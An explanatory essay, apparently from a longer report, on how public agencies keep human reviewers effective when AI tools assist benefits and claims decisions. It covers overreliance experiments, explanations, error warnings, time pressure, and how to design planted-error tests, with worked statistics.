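*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* later offered a reason, based on five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, because checking the explanation there took much less effort than solving the maze. Making the explanation easier to follow also reduced overreliance, as did paying more for correct answers.

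A simple version of this reasoning shows which explanations are worth having. Suppose a reviewer thinks the tool is wrong with probability *e*, would give up *v* minutes to avoid a mistake, and needs *c* minutes for a check that always finds the error. Checking is worthwhile if

*ev* > *c*

With *v* = 20, a check is worth doing if it takes up to two minutes when the tool is wrong 10% of the time, or up to 12 seconds when it is wrong 1% of the time. In 12 seconds, a reviewer can read a highlighted line of a bank statement, but not three paragraphs on how a model weighed 40 factors.

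Explanations can also discourage people from reading the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. The groups accepted wrong verdicts about equally often, so the explanations did no measurable harm there. The risk is greater with a long file, because reviewers may read nothing else if the explanation sounds complete.

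More detailed scores don't seem to help much either. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, half the participants saw a single score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The second group spent longer on the first screen but didn't look at more of the underlying details or choose better applicants.

Many safeguards make people follow a tool less often without making them better at telling when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that tested several ways of displaying an AI's advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice but didn't improve their ability to distinguish good advice from bad. The advice was correct 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the correct advice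 (20.8/75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7/25). Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have been right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a similar result from an experiment with 400 people. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI at the right times. An agency that counted only the errors caught would have missed that problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, also reports that several interventions had neutral or negative effects.

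### Warning staff about errors

The most useful evidence on warnings is an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people checked more after a warning about errors but not after a reminder of their responsibility. The reminded group also expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The 93 participants, mostly students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the researchers had made the dashboard overrate two applicants and underrate one.

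| | General information | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages that people opened for the first job. Neither message significantly improved people's choices of applicants, perhaps because the group with general information already got more than four out of five right. The warned group rated their own decisions more highly, which is a little worrying because those decisions weren't measurably better.

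The warning "The system may make errors" is also vague. A warning that the tool doesn't read the reference line on bank statements would help Dana's reviewer know where to look. An agency could easily compile a list of such specific errors from past overrides and appeals, but someone would have to update it whenever the software changed. Staff might also stop looking for errors that aren't on the list, so a test should include both listed and unlisted errors.

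### Regular work without the tool

Working without the tool is supposed to maintain reviewers' skills and habits. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. Practice without the tool might interrupt this process, but there is little evidence on how much practice reviewers need.

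The Polish colonoscopy study is discouraging because the doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still worked without AI nearly half the time. If the rate fell because they made less effort, more days without AI may not help.

This safeguard at least adds little time if it applies to only a few cases. In the Home Office's pilot, an interview summary saved about 23 minutes per case. If caseworkers did one case in 20 without a summary, the average saving would drop to just under 22 minutes. If the agency picked those cases at random, it could also regularly compare unaided decisions with assisted ones.

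### Time to check

None of these safeguards works if reviewers don't have time to use them. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left too few resources, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). Rojas, who works in computing rather than claims, wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and be continuously monitored. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

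The same shortage would affect claims offices, where cutting staff would reduce proper checks by a larger proportion than the staff cut. Suppose a reviewer has 420 minutes a day for 120 files, a glance takes one minute and a proper check takes six. Glancing at every file takes 120 minutes, and the remaining 300 are enough to extend half of those glances, 60, into proper checks. If the agency cuts a quarter of its reviewers, each remaining reviewer has 160 files. Glancing at them all leaves 260 minutes, enough to check 52 files properly, or about a third. The office still processes the same number of files, so managers may not notice any change.

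Time pressure can also make people rely more on the tool in the cases they do consider. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved further towards the AI's assessment when they were short of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a related point Green made about Google's Gmail, where the people overseeing an algorithm are "on a tight schedule".

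Agencies' descriptions of their tools usually leave out reviewers' working conditions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined Dutch public registers of algorithms, including an entry for Avola, a tool that recommends whether someone is eligible for benefits. The entry emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that it doesn't describe the conditions caseworkers work under. Caseworkers may be short of time, and have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation to quality-assurance staff.

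*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a tool should carry no career penalty when managers measure throughput. That seems right, and experiments with financial incentives are consistent with it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI and to be correct. An agency that rewards only the number of files closed encourages reviewers to defer to the tool, even when it is wrong.

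An agency that can't do enough checking could use the tool on fewer kinds of case, or concentrate proper checks on decisions that would take money away from someone. Where the law allows, it could also automate the simplest decisions openly and use reviewers' time for the rest. Any of these would be more honest than presenting a 30-second review as oversight.

### A test with planted errors

An agency can test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them cases whose correct outcomes it already knows. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests something similar in *Human review*, which lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option. Full trials are also possible in benefits work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised controlled trial, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*,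 and found that AI might make different adjudicators' decisions more alike. More consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, so a test still needs cases with known correct outcomes.

The agency could start with closed cases, change the identifying details and have two experienced reviewers agree on the right result for each. It would run the tool on these files and correct any mistakes in the output. Then it would plant a known error, such as a loan listed as income or a missing receipt, in a random selection of the files. The test files would appear among the reviewer's ordinary work but would be blocked from triggering a real payment or letter.

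Managers should tell staff that test files will appear, but not which ones they are. Reviewers who discover secret test files may reasonably conclude that their managers want to catch them out. The announcement will probably make people more careful for a while, so the result is an optimistic estimate of how many errors they normally catch. If reviewers miss half the errors when they know some are coming, they are unlikely to do better in an ordinary week.

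A comparison group should decide the same files without the tool. These invented results show why the agency needs all three figures:

| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| With the tool, error planted | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| With the tool, output correct | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Without the tool | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Reviewers caught half of the planted errors and rejected 5% of the correct outputs. Without the tool, they would have got 75% of the files right, so planted errors lowered accuracy on those files by 25 percentage points. If the real tool is wrong on one file in ten, reviewers who use it would get 90.5% right (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 95%), compared with 75% without it. The agency has good reason to keep this tool and to work on reducing the errors that reviewers miss.

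Sixty planted errors give only a rough answer. The 95% margin of error for catching 30 of them is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 0.13

The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. The 25-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is large enough to show that the errors did harm, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how much. Testing a safeguard is harder because the agency would need nearly 400 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 60%.

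These margins assume that every result is independent. If six reviewers see ten planted errors each, one careless reviewer can affect a sixth of the results. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the same reviewer's results would widen the margin from 13 points to about 17. It is better to give 60 reviewers one planted error each.

A small office can't run this test alone, though several offices with the same tool could pool their results. Large agencies have enough cases to run it themselves. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' tool was handling about 50,000 decisions a month in April 2026, so 400 test files would add less than 1% to a month's work.

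### How a trial can change the way officials respond

Even a large randomized experiment can mislead an agency, because officials adapt to what they are shown. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) uses the example of an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge making pretrial release decisions saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. The usual analysis assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect how the judge handles the next.

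A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore a score that is available only half the time. Suppose she starts following scores once they appear in more than 60% of her cases. A trial that shows them in 50% would find no effect on her decisions, and the county might conclude that the score is harmless. If the county then showed the score in every case, she would follow it every time. In Grimon and Mills' child-protection trial in Colorado, teams saw the score for only about half of the households, so a full rollout might produce different results.

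Raji and Liu model two other ways a trial's design could matter. If the tool flags too many cases as high-risk, officials may run out of capacity to respond and start ignoring the flags. They may also stop trusting the tool if they see it make many mistakes. Raji and Liu explored these mathematical models with simulations based on the Dane County data, so the results don't show how large the distortion would be in a benefits office.

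The effect of visible mistakes matters most in a planted-error test. If a quarter of the test outputs are wrong and reviewers notice, they will become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in normal work. Trust can have the opposite effect and make them catch fewer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Most real tools don't go from a perfect start to 12 errors in 40 suggestions, so the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

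An agency can limit these problems by planting errors rarely, perhaps in one of every 100 files, and by waiting until the test ends to tell reviewers which files were planted. It should assign each reviewer or office to work either with or without the tool, so that nobody switches between the two from file to file. It could also show the tool in half of the cases at some offices and in all of them at others, to see whether seeing it more often changes how often reviewers follow it.

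The agency should repeat the test, as Spatola recommends, because a test in the first month can't show what happens after two years of nearly perfect output. It should also retest after major software updates and decide before testing what result would make it change or withdraw the tool. Langer and colleagues warn that, without clear standards, an organisation can defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.
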